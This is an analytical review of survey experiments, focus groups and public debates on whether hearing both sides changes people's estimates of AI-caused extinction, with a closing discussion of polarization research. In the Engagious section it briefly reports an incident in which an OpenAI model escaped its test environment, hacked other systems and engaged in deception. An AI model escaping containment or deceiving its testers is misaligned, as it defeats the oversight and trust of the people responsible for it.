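Most people came to think extinction less likely. If the argument and its counterarguments had merely canceled out, about as many would have come to think it more likely. Logic alone doesn't explain this result. A reader who accepts the point about elephants and beetles has learned that one argument for extinction is weak, which is a reason to ignore that argument but not to think extinction less likely than before reading it.

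Some readers may already have believed a rough version of the argument, perhaps from films, and first met the objection in the survey. Only the objection was new to them, so it was reasonable to lower their estimate. Others may have reasoned that if this was the best case anyone could make, the danger must be smaller than they had assumed. People may also have given most weight to what they read last, since the counterarguments always came below the argument and were left unanswered.

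A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, hoping this would remove the effect of merely seeing that an objection exists and leave the effect of the argument itself. But if people are swayed most by what they read last, the reply might reverse the shift in concern again. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by also varying the order, so that some people read the objection before the argument.

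### How much of the movement was noise?

Among participants who saw no counterarguments, mean P(doom) rose by only about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 6.8 after the articles and videos in Georgiadis's first set of surveys. These participants read only a few lines, and their initial P(doom) was also higher, with a mean of 24% and a median of 11%.

The average change is so small that even its direction is uncertain. About 455 people in the main round would have read a real argument. If their individual changes had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.4 to 2.2 points. If the standard deviation were 15 points, the interval would include zero.

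The figure also depends on how Grace and Young converted answers into numbers. Some participants typed a percentage, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range, such as 5–25%. For the buttons, they used something like the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two ends), which puts 5–25% at about 11%, compared with a midpoint of 15%. A person who moved from the 1–5% button to the 5–25% button therefore counts as rising by about 9 points with the geometric mean and 12 with the midpoint.

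People with sliders changed their answers much more often, in both directions, than people who used buttons or typed a number, probably because it's hard to hit the same spot twice without remembering the number. This noise increases both the share who go up and the share who go down, so an argument that had no effect can appear to divide people. More surprisingly, people with buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed a number, although a small change of mind would usually leave them on the same button.

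Buttons also produced substantially lower estimates before anyone had read an argument. Young attributes this to the "less than 1%" and "1–5%" buttons making low answers seem more acceptable. Rethink Priorities saw something similar with its verbal categories. Differences between formats can easily exceed a rise of 1.3 points, which is another reason to be wary of comparing rounds.

The placebo was a short argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. It ranked third from last at raising P(doom) but third for how compelling people found it.

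The placebo's low rank on P(doom) is weak evidence that the real arguments worked. If all eleven texts had the same effect, the placebo would finish in the bottom three 27% of the time by chance. Its high rating for being compelling may reflect that it is a good argument that AI will change music. People can rate a text as compelling without considering whether it has anything to do with extinction, so researchers shouldn't use the rating as a substitute for measuring a change in belief.

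The public may be better at telling arguments from random noise than the placebo result suggested to Grace. Apart from the placebo, the arguments that Grace and Young considered worst were about AI's opaque inner workings, competition between many parties, and large impacts bringing large risks. These were also roughly the worst at raising P(doom). The arguments that raised it most described human affairs getting out of hand through people misusing power, dangerous new technologies or the speed of change. Arguments about AI as a hostile new agent came next. With around 45 readers per argument, though, differences between neighboring ranks mean very little.

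### When experts sound reassuring

The AI Impacts argument from expert opinion came last, behind even the music placebo, possibly because it included a number. According to a commenter, it told participants that experts put substantial credence, such as 5%, on human extinction. Participants' own estimates averaged 24%, and someone who has just answered 24% has a good reason to lower their estimate on learning that experts say 5%. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the persuasiveness of the Center for AI Safety's statement, which relies on its signatories but gives no number.

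The commenter suspected that people also state a higher P(doom) than they believe, and then shift toward whatever example the text gives them. Psychologists call this shift anchoring, and it can happen even when the number is irrelevant. Learning from experts is different because their estimates are evidence. Under either explanation, people who started below 5% should have moved up. Anyone could check this in the individual answers that AI Impacts has posted online.

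An argument meant to cause concern can therefore reassure readers who were more worried than the experts it cites. The Center's sentence avoids this problem because it contains no number, so the survey provides little evidence about how well that sentence works.

### Good news and bad news in one sentence each

In March 2020, well before ChatGPT, James Bingaman and colleagues ran an experiment in which one group read both sides. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, they gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI, then randomly assigned them to read a sentence about social progress, a warning, both in random order, or nothing more. According to the progress sentence, some people think AI can make life safer and solve many of the world's problems. According to the warning, some people think it brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity".

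The researchers then asked about developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it, and averaged the answers into a score from 0 (strongly opposed to AI) to 4 (strongly in favor).

| Text | People | Mean support for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 469 | 2.50 |
| Progress | 504 | 2.59 |
| Warning | 490 | 2.41 |
| Both | 473 | 2.55 |

Each sentence moved average support by 0.09 points in the expected direction, and people who read both finished close to the control group. The only statistically significant difference was between the progress and warning groups, and it was less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The averages are consistent with the two sentences cancelling each other out, but neither had a clear effect by itself, so there was little to cancel. Bingaman and colleagues report no support for their prediction that the combined group would differ from the other two.

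The 95% interval for the difference between the group that read both sentences and the control group runs from about −0.06 to 0.16 points. The two sentences may therefore have cancelled out completely, or their combined effect may have been as large as that of the progress sentence alone. Adding the progress sentence to the warning raised support by 0.14 points, while adding the warning to the progress sentence lowered it by only 0.04. The progress sentence might have been stronger, or the difference might be due to chance. The order of the sentences made no significant difference, which is mild evidence against the idea that the side presented last has more influence, at least when each side gets only one sentence.

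Pictures made no difference by themselves but changed the effect of the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the progress sentence with images of Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the warning with images of killer robots from films. That gap is more than twice as large as the overall gap between the two sentences, so text and pictures may reinforce each other when their messages agree.

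Neither sentence gives a reason, and the progress sentence does not answer the claim about the end of humanity. The experiment therefore shows only what happens to general support for AI when people hear in passing that opinions differ.

### A politician who sees both sides

Newer experiments often leave out a group that reads both sides. Brodeur and colleagues did not test their positive and negative messages together. Hou and colleagues included their Doomsday packet to check whether a single reading session could shift people's views at all, and they gave its readers no rebuttal.

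Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) included a balanced text in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In late 2024, they ran a preregistered survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A control group read nothing, and the others read a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician about automation, AI and the economy. The optimistic politician promised to promote the technology, and the pessimistic one promised to protect workers from it. The balanced one called the future uncertain, mentioned good and bad effects, and promised to do both. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so they took in far more than people who glance at a sentence.

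| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a concern |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |

The figures are differences from the control group in percentage points. The pessimistic statement had the larger effect by itself. The balanced statement moved people in the same direction, with about 60% of the pessimistic statement's effect on demand for intervention and about 45% of its effect on mentions of job losses. This fits Chong and Druckman's theory fairly well, since the stronger side prevailed when the two were presented together.

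A simpler explanation may be that the pessimistic half was weaker because it was shorter, not because the optimistic half answered it. All the statements had three paragraphs, so the balanced politician had less room to describe the dangers. To separate the two explanations, a study would need a group that read the full pessimistic statement followed by the full optimistic one.

The balanced statement also made people 3.5 points less willing to sign any of three petitions about AI, mainly because fewer chose the optimistic one. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on signing. Hearing both sides may raise demand for government action while making people slightly less inclined to act themselves. However, the statements were about jobs and wages, and people may respond differently to arguments about extinction.

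### Experts who bring their own rebuttals

Some people can supply the rebuttal themselves. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers. Field randomly assigned each to read one of three warnings or, as a control, a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. The warnings were an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an essay by the technologist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading.

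The experts' answers trended only slightly toward more concern, and no reading had a significant effect. Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews and may be defensive about them, with some seeing AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent.

Many of these experts already had a rebuttal in mind. Before reading anything, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 35% agreed that humans can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. When asked what was wrong with the reading, one expert objected that nobody can predict the future by extending a trend on a graph. Such readers may therefore have considered both sides even when they read only a warning, because they supplied the rebuttal themselves.

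The experiment was too small to show that warnings don't work on experts. Only 87 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the five-point scale, Field would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the true difference was at least nearly 0.7 points. Few of the texts researchers have shown to the public have had effects that large.

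Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety concepts tended to be less concerned, and proposed that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. If so, a good explanation should change some minds. But reading for under five minutes may not be enough to do that, or the concerned experts may have learned the concepts because they were already concerned.

### Weak opposition

The result of any two-sided test depends on how good the opposing text is. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt about each message as they heard it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes their reactions to a script in favor of safety rules and to an opposing, "techno-optimistic" one.

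Focus group participants disbelieved many of the optimistic script's claims about health, food and the economy. They also rejected the idea that AI would solve its own energy problem or serve as an endlessly patient tutor for children. The focus groups had no random assignment or control group, so they can't be used to measure how much either script changed anyone's mind. But they suggest that extravagant promises are weak rebuttals. An experimenter who paired an extinction argument with such promises might overestimate how well the argument holds up against stronger rebuttals.

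In the first round, the safety script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced them with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. The new script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Engagious reports that participants, most of whom had not heard of the incident, then found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

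As in the AI Impacts survey, both the text and the people reading it changed between rounds, so the comparison is only suggestive. But the second script did roughly what the commenter on that survey had recommended, by raising an objection that many listeners would have had anyway and then answering it.

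## What happens when an audience hears both sides in person?

A Harvard audience thought extinction more likely after an hour-long event in which a moderator put objections to an advocate of the extinction argument. In Toronto, where two skeptics debated two advocates, the audience's vote shifted slightly toward the skeptics. Both events gave people much more time with the two sides than any survey text does. But neither had random assignment or a control group, so something other than the arguments may have caused the shifts.

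### An hour at Harvard

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. On March 11, 2026, he summarized its case at Harvard in a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, who teaches in the physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One was that language models learn from human data, so they may be better than earlier kinds of AI at interpreting what people want. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

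Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They polled the audience anonymously online before and after the event, using the same questions. The main question was how likely AI is to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming companies develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven bands, from under 5% to above 95%, and the researchers calculated averages from the band midpoints.

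Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same band. If the 35 who moved had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 8,500 such events.

The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which Kestin and Soares describe as a rise from 50% to 70%. That makes the change look larger than it was, because the median of banded answers can jump from one midpoint to the next when a few people near the middle change bands. The share who put the risk at 40% or higher rose only from 57% to 65%.

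People also became surer of their estimates, even after an evening of counterarguments. Mean confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with 31 people becoming more confident and seven less.

The change in stated risk depended on how much people said they had already heard about the argument:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
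| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The one remaining person had heard nothing at all beforehand, and moved up.

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better placed to appreciate objections such as the one about language models. But the four-point fall comes from two people, each of whom probably dropped a single band. By chance, two people would move in the same direction half the time.

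### Were the newcomers persuaded?

The researchers conclude that such events are most likely to shift the views of newcomers. Nine newcomers raised their estimates and none lowered them, a pattern that random answering is unlikely to explain. People at every level of familiarity started with similar estimates, so the newcomers did not simply have more room to increase theirs.

A less obvious problem is that the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. People whom Soares had just convinced might feel they had known very little before, while those he hadn't convinced might decide they already knew the arguments. If so, the table would exaggerate how much newcomers can expect to change their views. Asking about familiarity before the event would have avoided this.

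These newcomers were also unusual. Like the rest of the audience, they started at roughly 50%, about twice Rethink Priorities' 2023 estimate for American adults. They may not have known the argument well, but they had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in the title. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Equally uninformed people with no interest in the subject might react quite differently.

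Social pressure could have had a similar effect to persuasion. People who have just listened to a confident speaker may give the answer he would like, especially if they know little about the subject. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the anonymous poll reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. They also note that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that these people really changed their minds. But the correlation was modest, at 0.29, and going along with a confident speaker could also produce it.

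The talk probably persuaded some of the newcomers. It gave them reasons they had not heard before, and most people who already knew those reasons kept the same answer. But the size of the effect, 12 points among 15 people, is much less certain than its direction.

### The cost of having no control group

Some of the rise at Harvard could have come from answering the question twice. To measure the effect of hearing both sides, the most useful comparison would have been with people who heard only the talk. For example, Soares's 13-minute talk could have raised the mean from 50.5% to 62%, with the counterarguments then undoing nearly half of that gain and bringing the mean down to 56.9%. Or the talk could have raised it only to 53%, with the objections giving Soares an opportunity to strengthen his case and his answers to Kestin raising the mean to 56.9%. The survey results are consistent with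 both possibilities. Giving the second survey to a randomly chosen half of the audience straight after the talk, and to the other half at the end, would have distinguished between them with little extra effort.

The missing answers could also make the effect look too large. About 180 people attended, so about 91 are missing from the results. Forty of them answered only the first survey, 24 answered only the second, and the rest apparently answered neither. If none of the 91 changed their minds, the average rise across the whole audience was about 3 points instead of 6. To cancel the rise, those 91 people would have had to lower their estimates by more than 6 points on average. That seems unlikely, though people who found the talk unconvincing may well have left sooner.

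Soares, the speaker, and Kestin, the moderator, also wrote the study, so they had an interest in the event having worked. Some of their choices favor that conclusion, such as leading with the jump in the median. They also used one-sided tests, testing for a rise in every group except the experts, where they tested for a fall. Their involvement is no reason to think they misreported anything, and they are frank about most of the study's limitations.

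The audience heard both sides only in a limited sense. Kestin raised the objections, but his role was to draw Soares out rather than defeat him, and no skeptic had separate time to build a case.

### Two against two in Toronto

At a Munk Debate in Toronto on June 22, 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

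Karl von Wendt, who firmly sided with Bengio and Tegmark, describes the format in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). Each debater had six minutes to open, followed by replies, about 40 minutes of open discussion and closing statements. By his account, the two skeptics, LeCun and Mitchell, disagreed on a good deal. LeCun expected superhuman AI but thought people would build it to be docile and keep it under control. Mitchell thought it was a long way off and that worrying about it drew attention away from the harms AI was already causing. A listener could therefore vote against the motion for either reason.

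Before the Munk debate on AI, 67% of the audience supported the motion that AI is an existential threat and 33% opposed it. Afterwards, 64% supported it and 36% opposed it, according to a reader who copied the figures from the debate's web page into the comments on von Wendt's post. The organizers' own record, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), lists a three-point swing and a win for the opponents. The opponents won with a minority of the vote because the rules award victory to the side that gains votes.

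### Why the vote measures little

The three-point swing is a net figure. The Munk Debates website introduced The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023) by saying that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. That would be true only if everyone who switched went the same way. If 15% of the audience had switched from supporting the motion to opposing it and 12% had switched the other way, the swing would also have been three points, but more than a quarter of the audience would have changed sides. At the start, 92% said they were open to changing their minds, but we can't tell from the result how many of them did.

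A yes-or-no vote also misses most changes of opinion. Tegmark put the risk above 10% and considered that high enough to worry about. Someone who agreed that 10% was high enough could have lowered their own estimate from 60% to 15% during the debate and voted for the motion both times.

The change in the vote may also reflect who replied. The electronic system broke down at the end, so the organizers collected the second vote by email, and it is unclear how many people responded. If nobody had changed their mind, but half the motion's supporters and 57% of its opponents had answered the email, measured support would still have fallen from 67% to 64%, as it did.

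Reports of the final count also differ. The recording of the debate showed 61% in favor at the end, but the later tally was 64%, a correction as large as the official swing. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, puts the opponents' gain at four points instead of three.

People can also vote tactically. The side that gains the most votes wins, so a committed opponent of the motion can help their side by voting for it first and against it later. If three in every hundred people did this, it would produce the Toronto swing. There is no sign that this happened in Toronto, but the Soho Forum, another debate series, labeled one of its results "open to question" after someone on Substack urged readers to vote tactically. In *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, Epstein doubts that the Substack post had any effect. He also calls a margin of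 2.43 percentage points a dead heat and says the Forum holds votes mainly to add drama. By that standard, the three-point swing in Toronto was nearly a draw. It was also small for a Munk Debate, since the median swing in the 33 with a recorded result is six points.

No later debate on AI and extinction seems to have published audience votes from both before and after. In November 2023, the Soho Forum (2023) held a debate on whether AI threatens humanity's survival in a way "that must be actively addressed by government". Even a careful vote on that motion would be hard to interpret, because a libertarian could accept the threat and still vote no. At University College London in February 2024, a speaker asked a mostly student audience who thought AI was an existential risk. About two thirds raised their hands, an organizer recalls in *Some thoughts from a University AI Debate*. That is close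 to the 67% in Toronto, but a single show of hands during a debate can't measure change.

### Up at Harvard, down in Toronto

Perhaps only the Harvard result needs explaining. The Toronto vote is compatible with no change in concern, or even a small rise that the email vote missed. It could also understate a fall. Von Wendt counted raised hands among the people visible behind the stage, found almost a tie, and suspected that the advocates had done worse than the official figures suggest.

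If the two audiences did move in opposite directions, the most plausible reason is that skeptics were present at only one event. At Harvard, Soares could answer each objection, and nobody was there to argue the skeptical side in reply. LeCun and Mitchell could reply to the advocates and then make closing statements. In the AI Impacts survey, too, estimates fell when counterarguments came last and went unanswered, so a rebuttal may need a defender, or at least the last word, to reduce concern.

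Audiences may also move toward whichever side's arguments are newer to them. One skeptical commenter on von Wendt's post became somewhat more sympathetic to Bengio after the debate, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell had made only points the commenter already knew and agreed with. The Harvard results fit this pattern, since people who knew the extinction argument well moved least. The Toronto debate took place three weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement made headlines, so the audience may have been less familiar with the skeptics' case.

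Audiences could respond to the debaters' manner as well as their arguments. Von Wendt speculates that Mitchell's dismissiveness made LeCun look like a moderate between two extremes, which gave undecided people a position they could comfortably take. Alexander and Pinker, who disagree about almost everything else on the subject, agree that in-person debates are confrontational and a bad way to find the truth.

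Finally, nearly three years separated the two events. Mitchell told the Toronto audience that AI would remain below human level for a long time. That was easier to believe in June 2023 than in March 2026, when AI systems were good enough to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

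## Does reading both sides push people further apart?

No study of AI seems to have tested this properly. On issues such as the death penalty and the minimum wage, people who disagree usually shift their views in the same direction after seeing the same material, so the gap between them stays about the same. Democrats and Republicans rate the dangers of AI similarly, but that is little evidence of how either group would respond to an argument.

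### Three results from one pair of texts

Suppose half of a group are believers, who put the chance of extinction at 60%, and half are doubters, who put it at 10%. They all read an extinction argument and a rebuttal, then give a new estimate.

| Result | Believers | Doubters | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 60% | 10% | 35% | 50 points |
| Parallel movement | 65% | 15% | 40% | 50 points |
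| Moderation | 50% | 15% | 32.5% | 35 points |
| Polarization | 65% | 5% | 35% | 60 points |

Polarization leaves the average at 35%, so an unchanged average settles nothing.

To tell these results apart, researchers can randomly assign some people to read both sides and others to read an irrelevant text, and then fit a regression:

Y = a + bT + cB + d(T × B) + error

Here Y is a person's estimate afterwards. T is 1 for people who read both sides and 0 for the control group, while B is 1 for believers and 0 for doubters. The effect on doubters is b, and the effect on believers is b + d. The interaction coefficient, d, is the difference between those effects, so it is positive if reading both sides widened the gap between believers and doubters and negative if it narrowed the gap. If believers in the control group stay at 60% and doubters at 10%, d is 0 for parallel movement, −15 for moderation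 and +10 for polarization.

The sign of d doesn't show whether people moved in opposite directions. If believers rose from 60% to 75% and doubters from 10% to 15%, d would again be +10, even though both camps became more worried. Researchers therefore need to report the effect on each camp as well as the difference.

Sorting people into two camps also loses information, since someone who starts at 2% and someone who starts at 30% may both count as doubters. Researchers can replace B with each person's starting estimate. In the moderation example, d would then be −0.3, so the effect is three points lower for every ten points higher a person starts.

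### Why before-and-after studies tend to find moderation

Without a control group, a study can find that views became more moderate even if the texts had no effect, because of regression to the mean. People rarely give exactly the same answer twice. Those who give unusually high answers the first time include some who would normally answer lower, so the group's average tends to fall the second time. The average among people who started unusually low tends to rise for the same reason.

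Regression to the mean can have a large effect. Suppose the answers have the same average (35%) and the same spread both times, and the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.8. The expected second answer is then 35 + 0.8 × (first answer − 35). Believers drop from 60% to 55% and doubters rise from 10% to 15%, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 40 without anyone having changed their mind. With a correlation of 0.6, it would shrink to 30.

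Regression to the mean can also hide polarization. Suppose believers and doubters start 50 points apart, and reading both sides widens the gap by ten points while random variation narrows it by ten. The readers' gap would still be 50 points, so reading would appear to have had no effect. In a control group, however, the gap would shrink to 40 points, and the regression would give the correct d of +10.

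### The case for expecting polarization

In 1979 the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper had 48 Stanford students, half firmly in favor of the death penalty and half firmly against it, read about two invented studies. One study suggested that the death penalty deters murder and the other suggested the opposite. The students also read criticisms of both, then rated how far their views had moved on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more favorable to the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points less favorable. Each group also thought the study supporting its view was the better one. Lord, Ross and Lepper concluded that social science would often intensify debates rather than calm them.

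If they were right, arguments about extinction should be especially divisive, because nobody can settle the question with an experiment and both camps can find something they like in a pair of opposing texts.

Taber and Lodge's *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006) describes habits that could push people further apart. In experiments on gun control and affirmative action, people rated arguments they agreed with as stronger and argued against the others. When they could choose their sources, they preferred ones likely to agree with them. Taber and Lodge report that these habits made people's attitudes more extreme. Similarly, someone who believes AI could cause extinction might read a rebuttal, think of several answers to it, and finish more convinced than before.

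The political scientist Alexander Coppock accepts that people have these habits but doubts that they cause polarization. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021), he points out that participants in the part of the study that measured polarization chose what to read from four sources, including the National Rifle Association and Citizens Against Handguns. The two camps chose differently, so they were not responding to the same material.

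Differences in what people read could be enough to push them apart, even if everyone responds to each text in the same way. Suppose an extinction argument raises anyone's estimate by five points and a rebuttal lowers it by five. Believers who start at 60% and doubters who start at 10% will stay there if they read both. If believers read only the argument and doubters read only the rebuttal, they will move to 65% and 5%.

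People can still be moved by evidence they think little of. Coppock imagines a skeptic who gives climate change a 1% chance of being real and thinks scientists would almost certainly report warming either way, with a 99% chance if climate change is real and 98% if it isn't. After such a report, Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, raises the skeptic's 1% to 1.01%. That is a very slight move toward the report's conclusion, even though the skeptic still considers the report nearly worthless.

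### Adding the missing comparison

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, redesigned the death penalty study so that people were randomly assigned different mixes of evidence to read. They also ran experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. In all three, they recorded people's views in a separate survey beforehand.

In the gun control experiment, run shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, a representative sample of 2,122 Americans read evidence for stricter laws, evidence against them, or nothing. Evidence against stricter laws lowered support for them by about 7 percentage points among supporters and 3 among opponents, though the 3-point drop could be due to chance. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information people read, among supporters and opponents alike.

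In two of the experiments, some people heard both sides. The minimum wage experiment had 1,169 participants, who watched either one video from each side, two from the same side or two irrelevant ones. The death penalty experiment had 686 participants, who read two reports that could each be favorable, unfavorable or inconclusive. Both participant counts come from the paper's *Errata*.

The regression tables give the effect of hearing both sides on each camp, after adjusting for people's earlier answers and backgrounds:

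| Outcome | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred minimum wage | +$0.60 | +$0.49 |
| Support for raising the minimum wage (1–7) | −0.34 | −0.07 |
| Support for the death penalty (1–7) | +0.06 | +0.19 |
| Belief that the death penalty reduces crime (1–7) | +0.30 | +0.28 |

The comparison groups watched two irrelevant videos or read two inconclusive reports. In every row, both camps moved in the same direction. Only the two wage figures and the opponents' +0.30 are statistically significant, and none of the differences between the camps is. The camps' shifts were most similar on whether the death penalty reduces crime, a belief on which Lord, Ross and Lepper had found students moving apart.

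There is a hint of polarization in the unadjusted estimates, where hearing both sides lowered support for raising the minimum wage by 0.70 points among opponents and only 0.01 among supporters, which widened the gap. The adjusted estimates are probably more reliable, because they account for each person's earlier views. Answers were also more spread out after one pair of opposing videos than after the irrelevant ones, with a standard deviation of 2.09 instead of 1.64. But the standard deviation after another opposing pair was also 1.64, and only 93 people watched the irrelevant videos. A wider spread can also come from some people moving further than others in the same direction.

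### Asking people whether they have changed

The way Lord, Ross and Lepper measured change also helps explain their result. They asked students how far their views had moved, instead of asking for their views twice and calculating the difference.

Guess and Coppock asked the same question of the 118 people in their experiment who read one report from each side. Supporters of the death penalty said they had moved 2.6 points toward it, and opponents said they had moved 3.1 points away from it, an even wider split than in 1979. Yet compared with people who read inconclusive reports, both groups had shifted slightly in favor of the death penalty. When people are asked how much their views have changed, they probably answer by saying which side they are on.

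Other researchers repeated the 1979 study, calculated the change from answers given before and after reading, and did not find polarization. But the comparison group matters more than the type of question. Guess and Coppock compared randomly assigned groups and reached the same conclusion with either type of question.

Wilson's pilot on AI risk used this kind of question, which asks people to report how their own views changed. If a researcher asked it after showing people both sides, believers might say they had grown more worried and doubters less, even if neither group's level of concern had changed. Asking for P(doom) before and after, as AI Impacts did, avoids this problem but still requires a control group.

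### What parallel movement leaves open

Coppock's book draws on 23 survey experiments to argue that persuasion generally moves people who disagree in the same direction, by small and similar amounts. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that debate makes disagreement worse. But in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of the book, Diana Mutz objects that it doesn't explain how people would ever come to agree, since the original gap never closes if everyone moves in parallel.

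Another critic in the discussion, John Sides, asks how to interpret a message that moves one party two or three times as far as the other. The gap between the parties would narrow if the one that started out less persuaded moved further, and widen if the more persuaded one did. Sides wonders whether bias explains the unequal movement, but the response scale can also produce it.

Suppose an extinction argument multiplies everyone's odds by 1.5. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 60% has odds of 3 to 2, which become 9 to 4, or 69%. Someone at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which become 1 to 6, or 14%. Both gave the argument the same weight, but the gap between them grew from 50 points to 55. A rebuttal that divides the original odds by 1.5 takes them to 50% and 7%, narrowing the gap to 43. In this range, then, a successful warning can seem to polarize people and a successful rebuttal can seem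 to bring them together, even if nobody is biased. Researchers could check for this by running the regression on the logarithm of the odds as well as on percentages.

Survey experiments also differ from ordinary politics. Coppock deliberately leaves out cues about which party supports an idea, but his critics note that most political messages contain them. People outside an experiment can also ignore arguments they dislike. Andrew Little, another critic, observes that people who see different information may move further apart in their views even if they would respond similarly to the same information.

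It is hard to know how well these findings apply to AI extinction. Most Americans have had much longer to form opinions about guns and the death penalty than about AI, so they may have less of a position to defend on AI. P(doom) is also a belief about facts, and Little says theories of learning more often predict agreement on such beliefs. But support for a pause on AI development also depends on people's values, so their estimates of the danger might converge while their views on a pause remain far apart.

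### What the AI studies can show

A convincing test would measure people's beliefs first, then randomly assign them to read both sides or neither. Each of the two-sided AI studies seems to lack at least one of these steps or to report only averages.

In the AI Impacts survey, 21 of the 40 people who saw counterarguments lowered their P(doom). This may have brought the people with high and low estimates closer together if most of the 21 started high, or moved them further apart if most started low. The individual answers could show which happened, but each group would have only about 20 people, and there was no randomly assigned control group. The best available comparison would be with people from later rounds who started with similar estimates.

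Bingaman and colleagues did use random assignment, and people who read both of their sentences supported AI about as much, on average, as the control group. This could mean that nobody's views moved, or that supporters of AI became keener while opponents became more hostile. Comparing the spread of answers in the two groups would be a partial check, even without a record of people's earlier views, because polarization would make the spread wider among those who read both sentences.

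Left-wing and right-wing voters may have responded quite differently to the balanced politician in the experiment on jobs and wages by Battiston and colleagues. The experiment had more than 11,000 participants, which gave it a better chance of detecting such a difference than any of the studies on extinction, although detecting a difference between groups' responses takes far more people than detecting an average effect.

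Field's study nearly had the right design for testing one-sided warnings, and it also grouped participants into safety researchers, academics and people in industry. But too few experts read each text to compare the effects by profession. Experts who knew more about AI safety were more concerned, but that doesn't show that they responded differently to the reading.

The Harvard survey breaks down its results by familiarity, but newcomers and experts started with similar estimates. The larger rise among newcomers therefore doesn't show whether believers and doubters moved closer together or further apart.

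### Democrats and Republicans

Comparing political parties, which many surveys allow, can miss polarization between believers and doubters, because people can be deeply divided over extinction without being divided by party. If half of each party were believers who put the risk at 60% and half were doubters who put it at 10%, both parties would average 35%. If a debate then pushed believers to 65% and doubters to 5%, both averages would still be 35%, and a poll comparing Democrats with Republicans would miss the change.

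Democrats and Republicans seem fairly close on the dangers of AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, found that 85% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. In each party, about half chose one of the top two levels of risk (49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans).

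Liberals trust AI scientists more than conservatives do, but the gap is much smaller than it is for climate scientists. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked national samples about scientists' competence, honesty, caution and usefulness, among other things. On a five-point scale, liberals rated AI scientists 0.48 points higher than conservatives did in 2024 and 0.28 points higher in 2025. The gap was 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. Political ideology accounted for about 2% of the variation in views of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 31% for climate scientists in 2023.

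*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, reports similar agreement on policy. In a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and 87% and 82% said Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI. The widest gap was on export controls, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported. Only about 340 respondents were Republicans, so the five-point gaps could easily be due to chance.

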